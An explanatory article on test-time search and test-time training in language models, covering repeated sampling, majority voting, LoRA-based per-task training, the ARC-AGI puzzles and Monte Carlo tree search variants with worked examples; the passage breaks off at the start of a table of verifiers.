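# Test-time search and test-time training in language models

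## Single-pass generation, repeated sampling and weight updates

Test-time search and test-time training both use extra computation on a single task after a language model's ordinary training has ended. Test-time search generates several full or partial solutions and uses scores to decide which to extend or return. Test-time training updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with a few steps of training on data from the task itself before the model answers. Both are alternatives to the usual method, in which the model writes a single response from beginning to end.

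### One response, left to right

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A random draw picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, y_T is therefore a product with one factor per token:

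p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

In single-pass generation, a language model writes one response from left to right, with no outside scoring or selection. The probability of each token depends on the same weights, which do not change during generation.

A model can still use more computation within a single pass by writing more. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and even a long one counts as single-pass generation. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) reproduces the standard example, which asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt's worked example gave only an answer, the model replied 27. When the worked example also showed its arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which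 is correct. Its later tokens depended on the intermediate result it had written, so it had two easy sums to do instead of one harder one. In those early experiments, the benefit was large on complex problems for models above 100 billion parameters and small on simple problems. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to make reasoning models that write long chains of thought by default.

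The same dependence on earlier text is also the weak point. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, call left-to-right generation irrevocable, because the model cannot revise a token after the draw. A wrong number in the third line stays there, and every later token depends on it. How bad is this? One well-known argument makes it look fatal. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and longer answers do worse still. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) sets out this argument in order to reject it, on the ground that errors do not fall evenly on all tokens. It proposes two error rates, a higher one for k key tokens and a much lower one for the other n − k:

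P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Suppose that a 100-token answer has 5 key tokens, each with a 5% error rate, and that each of the other tokens has a 0.01% error rate. The answer is then right about 77% of the time. Under these assumptions, the length of the answer matters much less than the number of places where the reasoning can go wrong.

The evidence suggests that models quite often notice a mistake and write a correction after it, but not reliably. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 chains of thought for each of 60 competition-mathematics questions from two small open reasoning models. They cut each chain at the first "Alternatively", a word that tends to mark a change of approach, and made the model answer from that opening alone. Where the opening led to a wrong answer, the accuracy of the full chain's answer was 40%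 lower. This is only a correlation, so they also tested the effect of a bad opening directly. They took a correct final explanation, deleted the sentences that gave the answer away, changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10, and placed the result at the start of a new chain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the intact version and 28.5% of the time after the altered one. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 71.4% and 37.0%. A nearly complete solution with a wrong number is an unusually misleading way to begin, so these drops probably overstate the harm of an ordinary mistake.

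*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a milder effect, with early errors carrying through to the final answer in 33.5% of cases, midway errors in 27.4% and late errors in 22.5%. Task difficulty mattered more than the error's position. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model tested corrected some of the errors planted in its reasoning, but all except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. So an early error sometimes leads a single pass to a wrong answer, more often on hard tasks, and there is then no other attempt to fall back on.

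### Sampling more than once

The obvious remedy is repeated sampling, which means running the model N times on the same prompt. The responses differ because each token is drawn at random. Repeated sampling starts every response from the prompt, whereas more elaborate searches, such as Monte Carlo tree search, branch in the middle of a solution.

The benefit is easy to calculate for a single task. Let p be the chance that one response is right. One response then fails with probability 1 − p. The runs share a prompt and a set of weights but no random draws, so they are independent, and the chance that all N fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one is right is what remains:

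P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each response is correct with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that all N = 10 responses fail is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, so at least one is correct about 65% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes 22 samples, and 99% takes 44.

| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
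| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If p is zero, no number of samples helps. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call such cases blind spots.

The formula holds for a single task but not for a benchmark average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and check it on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. The average failure rate over all the problems fell far more slowly, because a few problems had a tiny p. If a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark with p = 0.5 and the other half with p = 0.001, its average success rate is about 25%. With p = 0.25, the formula predicts that ten samples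 would cover 94% of the tasks, but they would actually cover about 50%.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Repeated sampling is of little use unless the correct answer can be identified among the samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, from precision, the ability to pick out that sample. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the best improvement from any of the paper's methods for choosing a final answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods often missed correct answers that were among the samples. Most correct answers do not appear to be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the same model's successful chains of thought on GSM8K, a set of easier school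 word problems, and judged over 90% of them sound.

Two selection rules recur in this literature. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples N complete responses and returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N samples N complete responses and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is anything that scores a candidate, from a proof checker to another language model.

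Majority voting works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose the right answer turns up in 30% of samples. If the other 70% are spread over dozens of different mistakes, a large vote will almost always select the right answer. If 40% of samples share one misconception, adding more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 very hard science questions and found that voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Best-of-N can select a right answer even when it is rare among the samples, but flaws in its verifier can lead it to choose a wrong one.

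Reasoning models have narrowed the gap between finding a right answer and recognising it, but have not closed it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 samples per question from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever one has been sampled, would therefore have corrected only 43% of the vote's errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap on factual questions. With 32 samples per TriviaQA question from a Qwen model, the majority vote was right 77.1% of the time, and a perfect selector would have been right 87.9% of the time.

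Better evidence about the candidates can close most of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among several. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. Their selector, which had language models criticise the candidate fixes and compare them in pairs, reached 76.4%. They also prove that more samples cannot substitute for such evidence. In their construction, nearly every candidate is good, but a selector with no information about which one is bad does no better than chance.

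### Changing the weights for one task

Sampling can only bring out what the fixed weights already make possible. The other approach is to move the weights.

Training a language model starts with a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a known token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token: about 4.6 if it gave 1%, and about 0.7 if it gave 50%. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

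new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls the size of each weight update. Pretraining repeats these updates over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, more specific dataset, starting from pretrained weights.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model for one puzzle would be slow and would leave a full altered copy of the model to store. A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) avoids this. The original weight matrix W stays frozen and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to it:

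W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling constant. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. *ARCANA* (2026), a puzzle-solving system, uses r = 8 and takes 50 training steps per task.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes test-time training for language models. For each task, the system starts from the model's original weights, builds a small temporary dataset out of the task, takes a few gradient steps on a LoRA adapter, and answers with the adapter in place. It then discards the adapter, because what the model learned for one task may be wrong for the next. When Akyürek and colleagues trained a single adapter across many tasks, results got worse on puzzles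 that each had their own rule and better on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly language-based reasoning tasks. Some long-context architectures, such as the one in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), are also called "test-time training", but they take gradient steps to compress a long input into the weights as the model reads it, not to learn one task from its examples.

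### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Most of the research on per-task training, and a good deal of the research on search, uses one family of puzzles. François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019, and it later became ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder tasks in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) specifies that format. A task has at least two demonstration pairs, with a median of three, and one or more test inputs. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. Every task follows a different rule. The test taker has to work out the rule and construct the output for each test input, with two attempts per input.

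In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. People can solve such tasks without training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the interactive third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

The format suits both methods because each can use the demonstration pairs. A search over programs can run each candidate on the pairs and drop the ones that give the wrong output. Test-time training can use the pairs as its dataset, and can enlarge that dataset by rotating the grids or swapping the colours. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's public competition, no system that predicted output grids directly from a frozen model scored above 11%. The $1.1 million in prize money in 2024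 was a further incentive to work on these methods.

The ARC puzzles are a flawed benchmark. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, found that entries to the first competition, in 2020, together solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, mostly by brute-force program search, and they designed the second version to resist this. Recent models may also be familiar with the tasks before any search or test-time training. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of bare integers, its reasoning used ARC's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned.

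Researchers were already using "test-time adaptation" for vision models that adjust to new images when *ARC Prize 2024* applied the phrase more loosely to methods for solving ARC puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 paper then made it an umbrella term, defining Test-Time Adaptation (TTA) as adapting a model dynamically through either test-time search or test-time gradient descent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Chollet treats 2024 as the year when AI research turned to TTA. His definition includes chain-of-thought synthesis, and therefore reasoning models. The narrower definition covers only test-time search and test-time training. It excludes a model that writes one long chain with nothing outside it scoring or choosing, because that is single-pass generation.

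## How Monte Carlo tree search runs over reasoning steps

Repeated sampling discards whatever a failed attempt got right. If a ten-line solution goes wrong on its ninth line, the next sample has to get the first eight lines right again. A tree search keeps those eight lines and tries other ways of writing the ninth, so it needs a rule for choosing which partial solution to extend next. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, is one such rule.

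### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, going back to an earlier step often helps. The player has to make 24 from four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. From 2, 5, 8 and 11, one solution is 11 − 5 = 6, then 8 ÷ 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. A player who starts with 5 + 8 = 13 can't reach 24 without undoing that step, because no combination of 2, 11 and 13 makes 24.

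*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) used this puzzle. At each step, GPT-4 proposed several next equations and judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The program kept the five most promising partial solutions for the next step. This method solved 74% of the puzzles, while GPT-4 writing a single chain of thought solved 4%. The task suits search very well because a solution has only three steps and the first often determines whether the puzzle can still be solved. Reasoning models can now try many combinations within one chain, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

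*Tree of Thoughts* searched the tree one level at a time, so if GPT-4 misjudged a good first equation, the search discarded it permanently. MCTS treats each score as a provisional estimate and can return to a less explored branch when the ones it favoured turn out worse than expected.

### A text as a game

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) defines text equivalents for the positions, moves and final results in a game program. A state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action appends the next stretch of text up to a delimiter, which is a newline in the paper's experiments, so each action adds one line of reasoning. A terminal node is a text that has ended, normally because it contains a final answer. In the puzzle above, the root of the tree holds only the four numbers, "11 − 5 = 6" is an action, and "6 × 4 = 24" leads to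 a terminal node.

Single tokens could also serve as actions, but a 200-token solution would then need a tree 200 levels deep. Using whole lines keeps the tree shallow but allows more possible moves at each level. In a board game, the rules fix the legal moves, whereas a language model could write its next line in too many ways to list. The search therefore samples a fixed number of lines from the model and treats them as the only moves. Since there are also no rules to decide who has won, a verifier has to score the finished answers and, in many systems, the unfinished ones as well.

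### One iteration in four phases

MCTS builds its tree over repeated iterations, each with four phases. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) adapts these phases from game programs to a language model in a system called RAP (Reasoning via Planning).

Selection starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node, the search scores every child with a formula and moves to the one with the highest score. It stops when it reaches a leaf, a node that has no children yet.

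In the expansion step, the language model samples several possible next lines, and each becomes a child of the selected leaf. If the leaf is terminal, the search skips to backpropagation.

Simulation estimates how good the new position is. The classic method is a rollout, in which the model continues from the new node to a final answer and the verifier scores the result. At each point of a rollout, RAP samples several candidate steps and takes the one with the highest immediate reward, leaving out the parts of the reward that take a lot of computation. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, replaced rollouts with a value network, a model trained to predict the final result from the current position. Ugadiarov and colleagues do the same for text, so their search doesn't have to finish every attempt.

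Backpropagation carries the score up the path to the root, adding one to each node's visit count and updating its estimated value. This step has the same name as the algorithm that computes gradients in training, but it doesn't change any weights.

When the iterations run out, the search can select its answer in several ways. It can start at the root and repeatedly follow the child with the highest value, return the path from the iteration that earned the highest reward, or return the most visited leaf and the path leading to it. Hao and colleagues often got the best results by returning the path with the highest reward.

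### The selection rule, worked by hand

Most of the intelligence of MCTS is in the selection formula. It has to go back to branches that have scored well (exploitation) and also try branches that it knows little about (exploration). RAP uses the UCT formula, which stands for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

Q(s,a) + w × √(ln N(s) / N(child))

Q(s,a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(child) is the number of visits to the node that the action leads to, and w is a constant. The square root is larger for children with fewer visits. The formula divides by zero for an unvisited child, so programs usually treat the result as infinite and try every child once before trying any child twice.

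AlphaZero uses a different formula, PUCT, which adds a prior probability for each action:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N_total / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average score of the iterations that have gone through action a from state s. It is 0 if there have been none.
- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the language model gives to the action before any search. Ugadiarov and colleagues sample a set of lines and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
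- N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken action a from state s.
- N_total is the number of times it has taken any action from state s.
- c is a constant that sets the weight on exploration. For mathematics, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, give typical values between 1 and 4.

Suppose the model has proposed three first steps for the puzzle with 2, 5, 8 and 11. Step A is 5 + 8 = 13, with a prior of 0.5. Step B is 11 − 5 = 6, with a prior of 0.3. Step C is 2 × 11 = 22, with a prior of 0.2. Only B can lead to 24, but A has the highest prior. With c = 1.5, c × P is 0.75 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.30 for C. On the first iteration there have been no visits, so the square root is zero and all three steps tie. The search breaks the tie by prior and picks A, which the value network gives a poor score of 0.2.

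| Iteration | Visits so far | A | B | C | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 + 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.575 | 0.45 × 1/1 = 0.450 | 0.30 × 1/1 = 0.300 | A | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.15 + 0.75 × 1.414/3 = 0.504 | 0.45 × 1.414/1 = 0.636 | 0.30 × 1.414/1 = 0.424 | B | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.15 + 0.75 × 1.732/3 = 0.583 | 0.9 + 0.45 × 1.732/2 = 1.290 | 0.30 × 1.732/1 = 0.520 | B | |

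On the second iteration, A's prior still outweighs its low score, so the search goes through A to one of the lines below it, such as 11 + 13 = 24 with the 2 left over, which scores 0.1. A's average falls to (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. On the third iteration, the search chooses B, which has no score yet, because A's average has fallen and B's exploration term has grown. B scores 0.9, and after that the search explores the lines that follow B.

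If every visit to B returns 0.9, the search keeps choosing B through the thirteenth iteration. On the fourteenth, C's exploration term reaches 1.08, above the totals of 1.05 for A and 1.04 for B, so the search tries C for the first time. With c = 3, it would have tried C on the seventh iteration. UCT, which ignores the priors, would have tried all three steps by the third iteration.

AlphaZero commits to one move at a time. It picks an action with a probability proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the most visited action. After thirteen iterations, the visit counts are 2 for A, 11 for B and 0 for C, so at τ = 1 the search would choose B 85% of the time and A 15%. The search then starts again with the chosen state as its root. Visit counts are a sensible guide if the search has spread its visits well, which it doesn't do in some of the experiments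 below.

### What a node holds

Wei and colleagues classify the published systems by what a node contains. In systems such as ReST-MCTS*, a node is the whole partial trace, from the prompt up to that point. The verifier therefore scores each node with the full context, but its input grows with each step and keeps any muddled early passage.

In RAP, each node represents one step and the state it leads to. For school word problems, the state is the set of quantities worked out so far, and a step is a sub-question, such as how many apples are left. The same language model, given a different prompt, answers the sub-question to produce the next state. The model can then judge a late step without rereading the earlier ones, and Hao and colleagues found that this made the last steps much easier.

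They tested this on Blocksworld, a planning task in which the solver rearranges blocks into specified stacks. The table gives the share of problems solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves needed.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
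| GPT-4, one chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

In one example, the chain of thought first put the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but made the other impossible to reach. RAP made the same mistake in its early iterations and then found another route. Tree search ought to fix this kind of error, but the large gap is not due to search alone. Unlike the chain of thought, RAP had a program that listed the legal moves in each state and gave a higher reward to states that met more of the goal conditions. On GSM8K, where no such help was available, RAP with ten iterations reached 48.6%, compared with 29.4% for one chain of thought and 46.8% for a majority vote over ten chains.

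In a third design, every node is a complete solution and each action rewrites one. In MCTSr, introduced in *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the root is a first answer or a dummy such as "I don't know." To expand a node, the model criticizes the answer and then writes a new version that addresses the criticism. The model also scores the new version itself, from −100 to 100. Because it tended to give every answer much the same score, the prompt includes an instruction to mark strictly, and the program lowers any score above 95.

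With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, MCTSr raised accuracy on MATH from 24.36% for a single answer to 35.74% after one rewrite, 47.14% after four rollouts and 58.24% after eight. A rollout is one rewriting iteration, which includes a criticism, a new answer and several rounds of scoring. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 2.36% to 11.79%. Eight rollouts use far more computation than one answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare MCTSr with a majority vote over the same number of tokens. *LLaMA-Berry* (2024) also combines rewriting with MCTS, but it replaces the model's scores with a trained model that compares solutions in pairs. The paper's conclusion lists the heavy computation that both MCTS and rewriting require as an obstacle to practical use.

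What each node represents mainly determines how soon the search gets feedback. If each node is a single reasoning step, the search can abandon a bad line of reasoning at once, but it needs a verifier that can judge unfinished reasoning, and its tree has many more nodes. If each node is a complete answer, the tree is smaller and the search can use any check that works on a finished answer, such as running a program, but it gets no feedback until the model has written the whole answer.

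### How scores travel back up

Suppose that three continuations of the same partial solution score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. How good is the partial solution? The plainest rule is to average, which gives 0.4. Ugadiarov and colleagues keep a running mean, so that a node with value v and N earlier visits changes like this when a new score arrives:

new v = (v × N + new score) / (N + 1)

Averaging makes sense in a game against an opponent, where a position with one very good line and many losing ones is risky. A search for a correct answer has no opponent and needs only one good continuation, which is an argument for taking the maximum, 0.9. Wei and colleagues list the maximum as the usual rule for code generation, where running the program gives a reliable check. With an unreliable verifier, the highest of many noisy scores often belongs to a wrong answer that was scored too high, and taking the maximum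 passes that error to every node above it.

MCTSr mixes the two ideas. It averages a node's own score with the value of its best child:

Q′(a) = ½ × (Q(a) + highest Q among the children of a)

If the partial solution in the example were a complete answer that scored 0.4, and its rewrites scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, its value would be the average of its own score and the best rewrite's score, (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. The node's own score, Q(a), is also a conservative estimate. The model marks each answer several times, and Q(a) is halfway between the lowest mark and the mean.

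RAP scores a step by averaging the rewards along each path that continues from it and taking the highest average. Suppose one path has step rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has 0.8 and 0.8. Their averages are 0.7 and 0.8, so the shorter path scores higher. Under a sum, the longer path would win by 2.1 to 1.6 despite its doubtful last step, because it has more steps. Some systems that answer questions from retrieved documents use the minimum instead, on the grounds that a chain of evidence is only as reliable as its least reliable step.

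rStar changes two other parts of the algorithm. It includes the language model's prior in the selection formula, much as PUCT does, and it takes the score for a finished chain from majority voting, so it needs no trained reward model.

### Fresh attempts and revisions

Standard MCTS gives each node a fixed number of children. This suits language models poorly because, as the results for repeated sampling showed, sampling the same prompt repeatedly keeps producing new answers. A search that allows only five first attempts may never find the right idea. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adaptive Branching MCTS (AB-MCTS), which removes the limit.

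In AB-MCTS, every node is a complete answer that a verifier can score immediately, for example by the share of public test cases a program passes, so no rollout is needed. Every node also has an extra child, the GEN node, which represents generating a new answer at that point. If the search selects the GEN node below the root, the model makes a fresh attempt from the prompt. Below an existing answer, the model writes a revision after seeing that answer, its ancestors and the feedback on them. The search reduces to repeated sampling if it always picks the GEN node at the root, and to a refinement loop if it always picks the one below the latest answer.

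To choose among the options at a node, AB-MCTS uses Thompson sampling. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over the score that a new answer would get. It draws one random number from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw. One version of the method uses a Beta distribution with two parameters:

α = 0.5 + the sum of the scores so far
β = 0.5 + the sum of (1 − score) so far

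An option with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 has α = 1.9 and β = 1.1, which gives a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.24. After twenty scores with the same average of 0.7, the mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Draws for options with few scores therefore vary more, and occasionally one is higher than the draw for an option with many good scores. This variation replaces the exploration term in PUCT.

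The difficulty is predicting the score of an answer that has not been generated yet. Another version, AB-MCTS-M, does this with a mixed model. It groups the answers that descend from each child and assumes that scores within a group vary around the group's average, and that the group averages come from a common distribution. A new child starts a new group, so the model predicts its score from that common distribution. When the existing children are all mediocre, the search is more likely to generate a new one if their scores differ widely than if they are similar.

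Misaki and colleagues gave each method 128 generations per problem and tried two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. LiveCodeBench and CodeContest consist of competitive programming problems, and the ARC-AGI test used 100 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, for which the model wrote Python programs. These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 37.8% | 37.9% | 15.0% |
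| Revising one answer repeatedly | 37.8% | 30.1% | 8.7% |
| Standard MCTS, five children per expansion | 36.7% | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| AB-MCTS, mixed model | 38.9% | 40.6% | 12.3% |
| AB-MCTS, Gaussian distribution | 39.1% | 40.2% | 13.0% |
| AB-MCTS, Beta distribution | 38.7% | 40.4% | 14.0% |

AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling on the programming problems by only one to three percentage points. Repeated sampling did better on the ARC puzzles. It also did better there with DeepSeek-V3, scoring 18.6% against 18.3% for the best version of AB-MCTS, while standard MCTS was narrowly best on LiveCodeBench with that model. At this budget, the advantage of AB-MCTS is consistency, since it came first or close to first on nearly every combination of model and benchmark, while each of the simpler methods did badly on at least one. The methods that revise most did worst on the ARC puzzles, probably because a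 wrong guess at a rule is a poor starting point for revision.

AB-MCTS benefited more than repeated sampling from a larger budget. When Misaki and colleagues extended the ARC-AGI run with DeepSeek-V3 to 512 generations, repeated sampling began to level off after about 200, while AB-MCTS kept improving and overtook it. They also tried three machine-learning competitions from MLE-Bench, where the best simple method was different each time. On one, which involves identifying the author of a passage of horror fiction, AB-MCTS reached an error of 0.38, against 0.45 for standard MCTS, the next best. On the other two, it roughly tied with the best simple method. They ran each competition only once because testing a single candidate could take up to an hour on a high-end graphics processor.

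Sakana AI, which developed AB-MCTS, repeated the comparison on ARC-AGI-2 with newer models in *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*. On each of 120 public tasks, a search could make up to 250 calls to OpenAI's o4-mini. Repeated sampling found a correct program for 23% of the tasks and AB-MCTS for 27.5%, a difference of about five tasks. Another version also chooses which model to call, using Thompson sampling over the models' past scores. With o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, it found a correct program for more than 30% of the tasks. On one task, o4-mini's program was wrong, but the other two models used it as a hint and found the correct rule.

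These percentages count a task as solved if any of the 250 programs was right, but the ARC rules allow only two answers. When Sakana AI picked two with a simple rule that favoured high-scoring programs found late in the search, the multi-model version solved 19.2%. It lost more than a third of its solved tasks at that stage, mostly because a program can fit all the demonstration pairs and still implement the wrong rule.

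### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

More search ought to help, or at worst do nothing. Ugadiarov and colleagues found cases where it does harm. They started from an earlier system that applied AlphaZero's search to language models and had done well with 5 to 15 simulations, the term in this literature for iterations. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on GSM8K and on the Game of 24, and trained a value network for each task. Then they raised the number of simulations and the width and depth of the tree. Beyond a moderate budget, accuracy fell:

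| Task | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Game researchers call this lookahead pathology, because looking further ahead produces worse decisions. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had concentrated its visits on a few actions and left the rest nearly unexplored. More simulations made the imbalance worse. Because AlphaZero's final choice follows the visit counts, the search usually chose the action it had favoured early, even where a better step was available. The worked example above has the same weakness on a small scale, since the search doesn't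 visit C in the first thirteen iterations. That does no harm if C is a dead end, but if the value network had overrated B and C were the only good step, the search would probably commit to B before it had looked at C.

ReSCALE modifies how the search allocates simulations at the root. Standard AlphaZero adds random (Dirichlet) noise to the root's priors so that the search occasionally tries unlikely moves. ReSCALE instead gives each action a starting score of g(a) + ln P(a), where P(a) is its prior and g(a) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Taking the M actions with the highest scores is equivalent to drawing M different actions at random according to their priors. For example, suppose actions A, B and C have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whose logarithms are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the random numbers are 0.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the scores are −0.59, 0.20 and −1.31, so B ranks first.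 Over many draws, A would rank first half of the time, as its prior implies.

Sequential Halving then divides the simulations among those M actions. With 8 actions and 24 simulations, halving down to one action takes three rounds, so each round gets 8 simulations. In the first round, every action gets one simulation, and the search drops the worst four. The remaining four get two each, and the search drops two more. The last two get four each, and the better one becomes the next step of the solution. This prevents any action from using up the budget before the others have been fairly tested. In the worked example, with three actions and 12 simulations, C would have had two simulations in the first round.

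After each round, the search ranks the remaining actions by the starting score plus a term for what it has learned:

g(a) + ln P(a) + (50 + highest visit count) × value of a

Because values are multiplied by at least 50, the priors determine which actions are considered but have little influence after that. A lead of 0.1 in value adds about 5 to the score, whereas raising the prior from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 0.9. Below the root, ReSCALE chooses actions using a similar combination of prior and value. For an unvisited action, it blends the value network's estimate with the average value of the action's visited siblings, giving the siblings more weight as their visits accumulate.

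Ugadiarov and colleagues removed the changes one at a time on GSM8K, with 50 simulations. The full method scored 60.1%. Removing the Gumbel noise lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and removing Sequential Halving lowered it by 4.7. So most of the benefit comes from Sequential Halving, which forces the search to spread its early visits.

ReSCALE gains only a little from a larger budget. On GSM8K, it needed roughly ten times as many tokens to go from 55.1% to 58.4%. The figures in the table are also averages over many settings of width, depth and simulations. On the Game of 24, the best single setting of the AlphaZero-style search was in the smallest budget group and reached 86.7%, slightly above ReSCALE's best result at any budget. A well-tuned small search may therefore do as well as a large one with a better selection rule. The model, Llama 2 7B, was also weak. With either search, it scored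 well below the 74.07% that Llama 3 8B reached on GSM8K in a single pass in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It is still an open question whether stronger models, with better value networks, suffer the same loss at large budgets.

Sequential Halving needs its budget fixed in advance because its rounds are planned around that budget. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) extends this idea with BG-MCTS, which takes the remaining tokens into account at every decision, searching widely at first and then focusing on completing the solutions it has begun. On mathematics problems with budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, it beat searches that stopped when the tokens ran out. One advantage is that a larger share of its trees contained at least one finished answer as the budget neared its end, whereas an ordinary tree search can use up all its tokens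 on promising partial solutions and have no answer to return.

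## How partial and finished reasoning is scored

Whether a search is worth running depends largely on the verifier that scores its candidates. A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The table lists the common verifiers, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Verifier | What goes in | What comes out | How developers obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
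| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof of it | Valid or invalid | They write a program, with no training |
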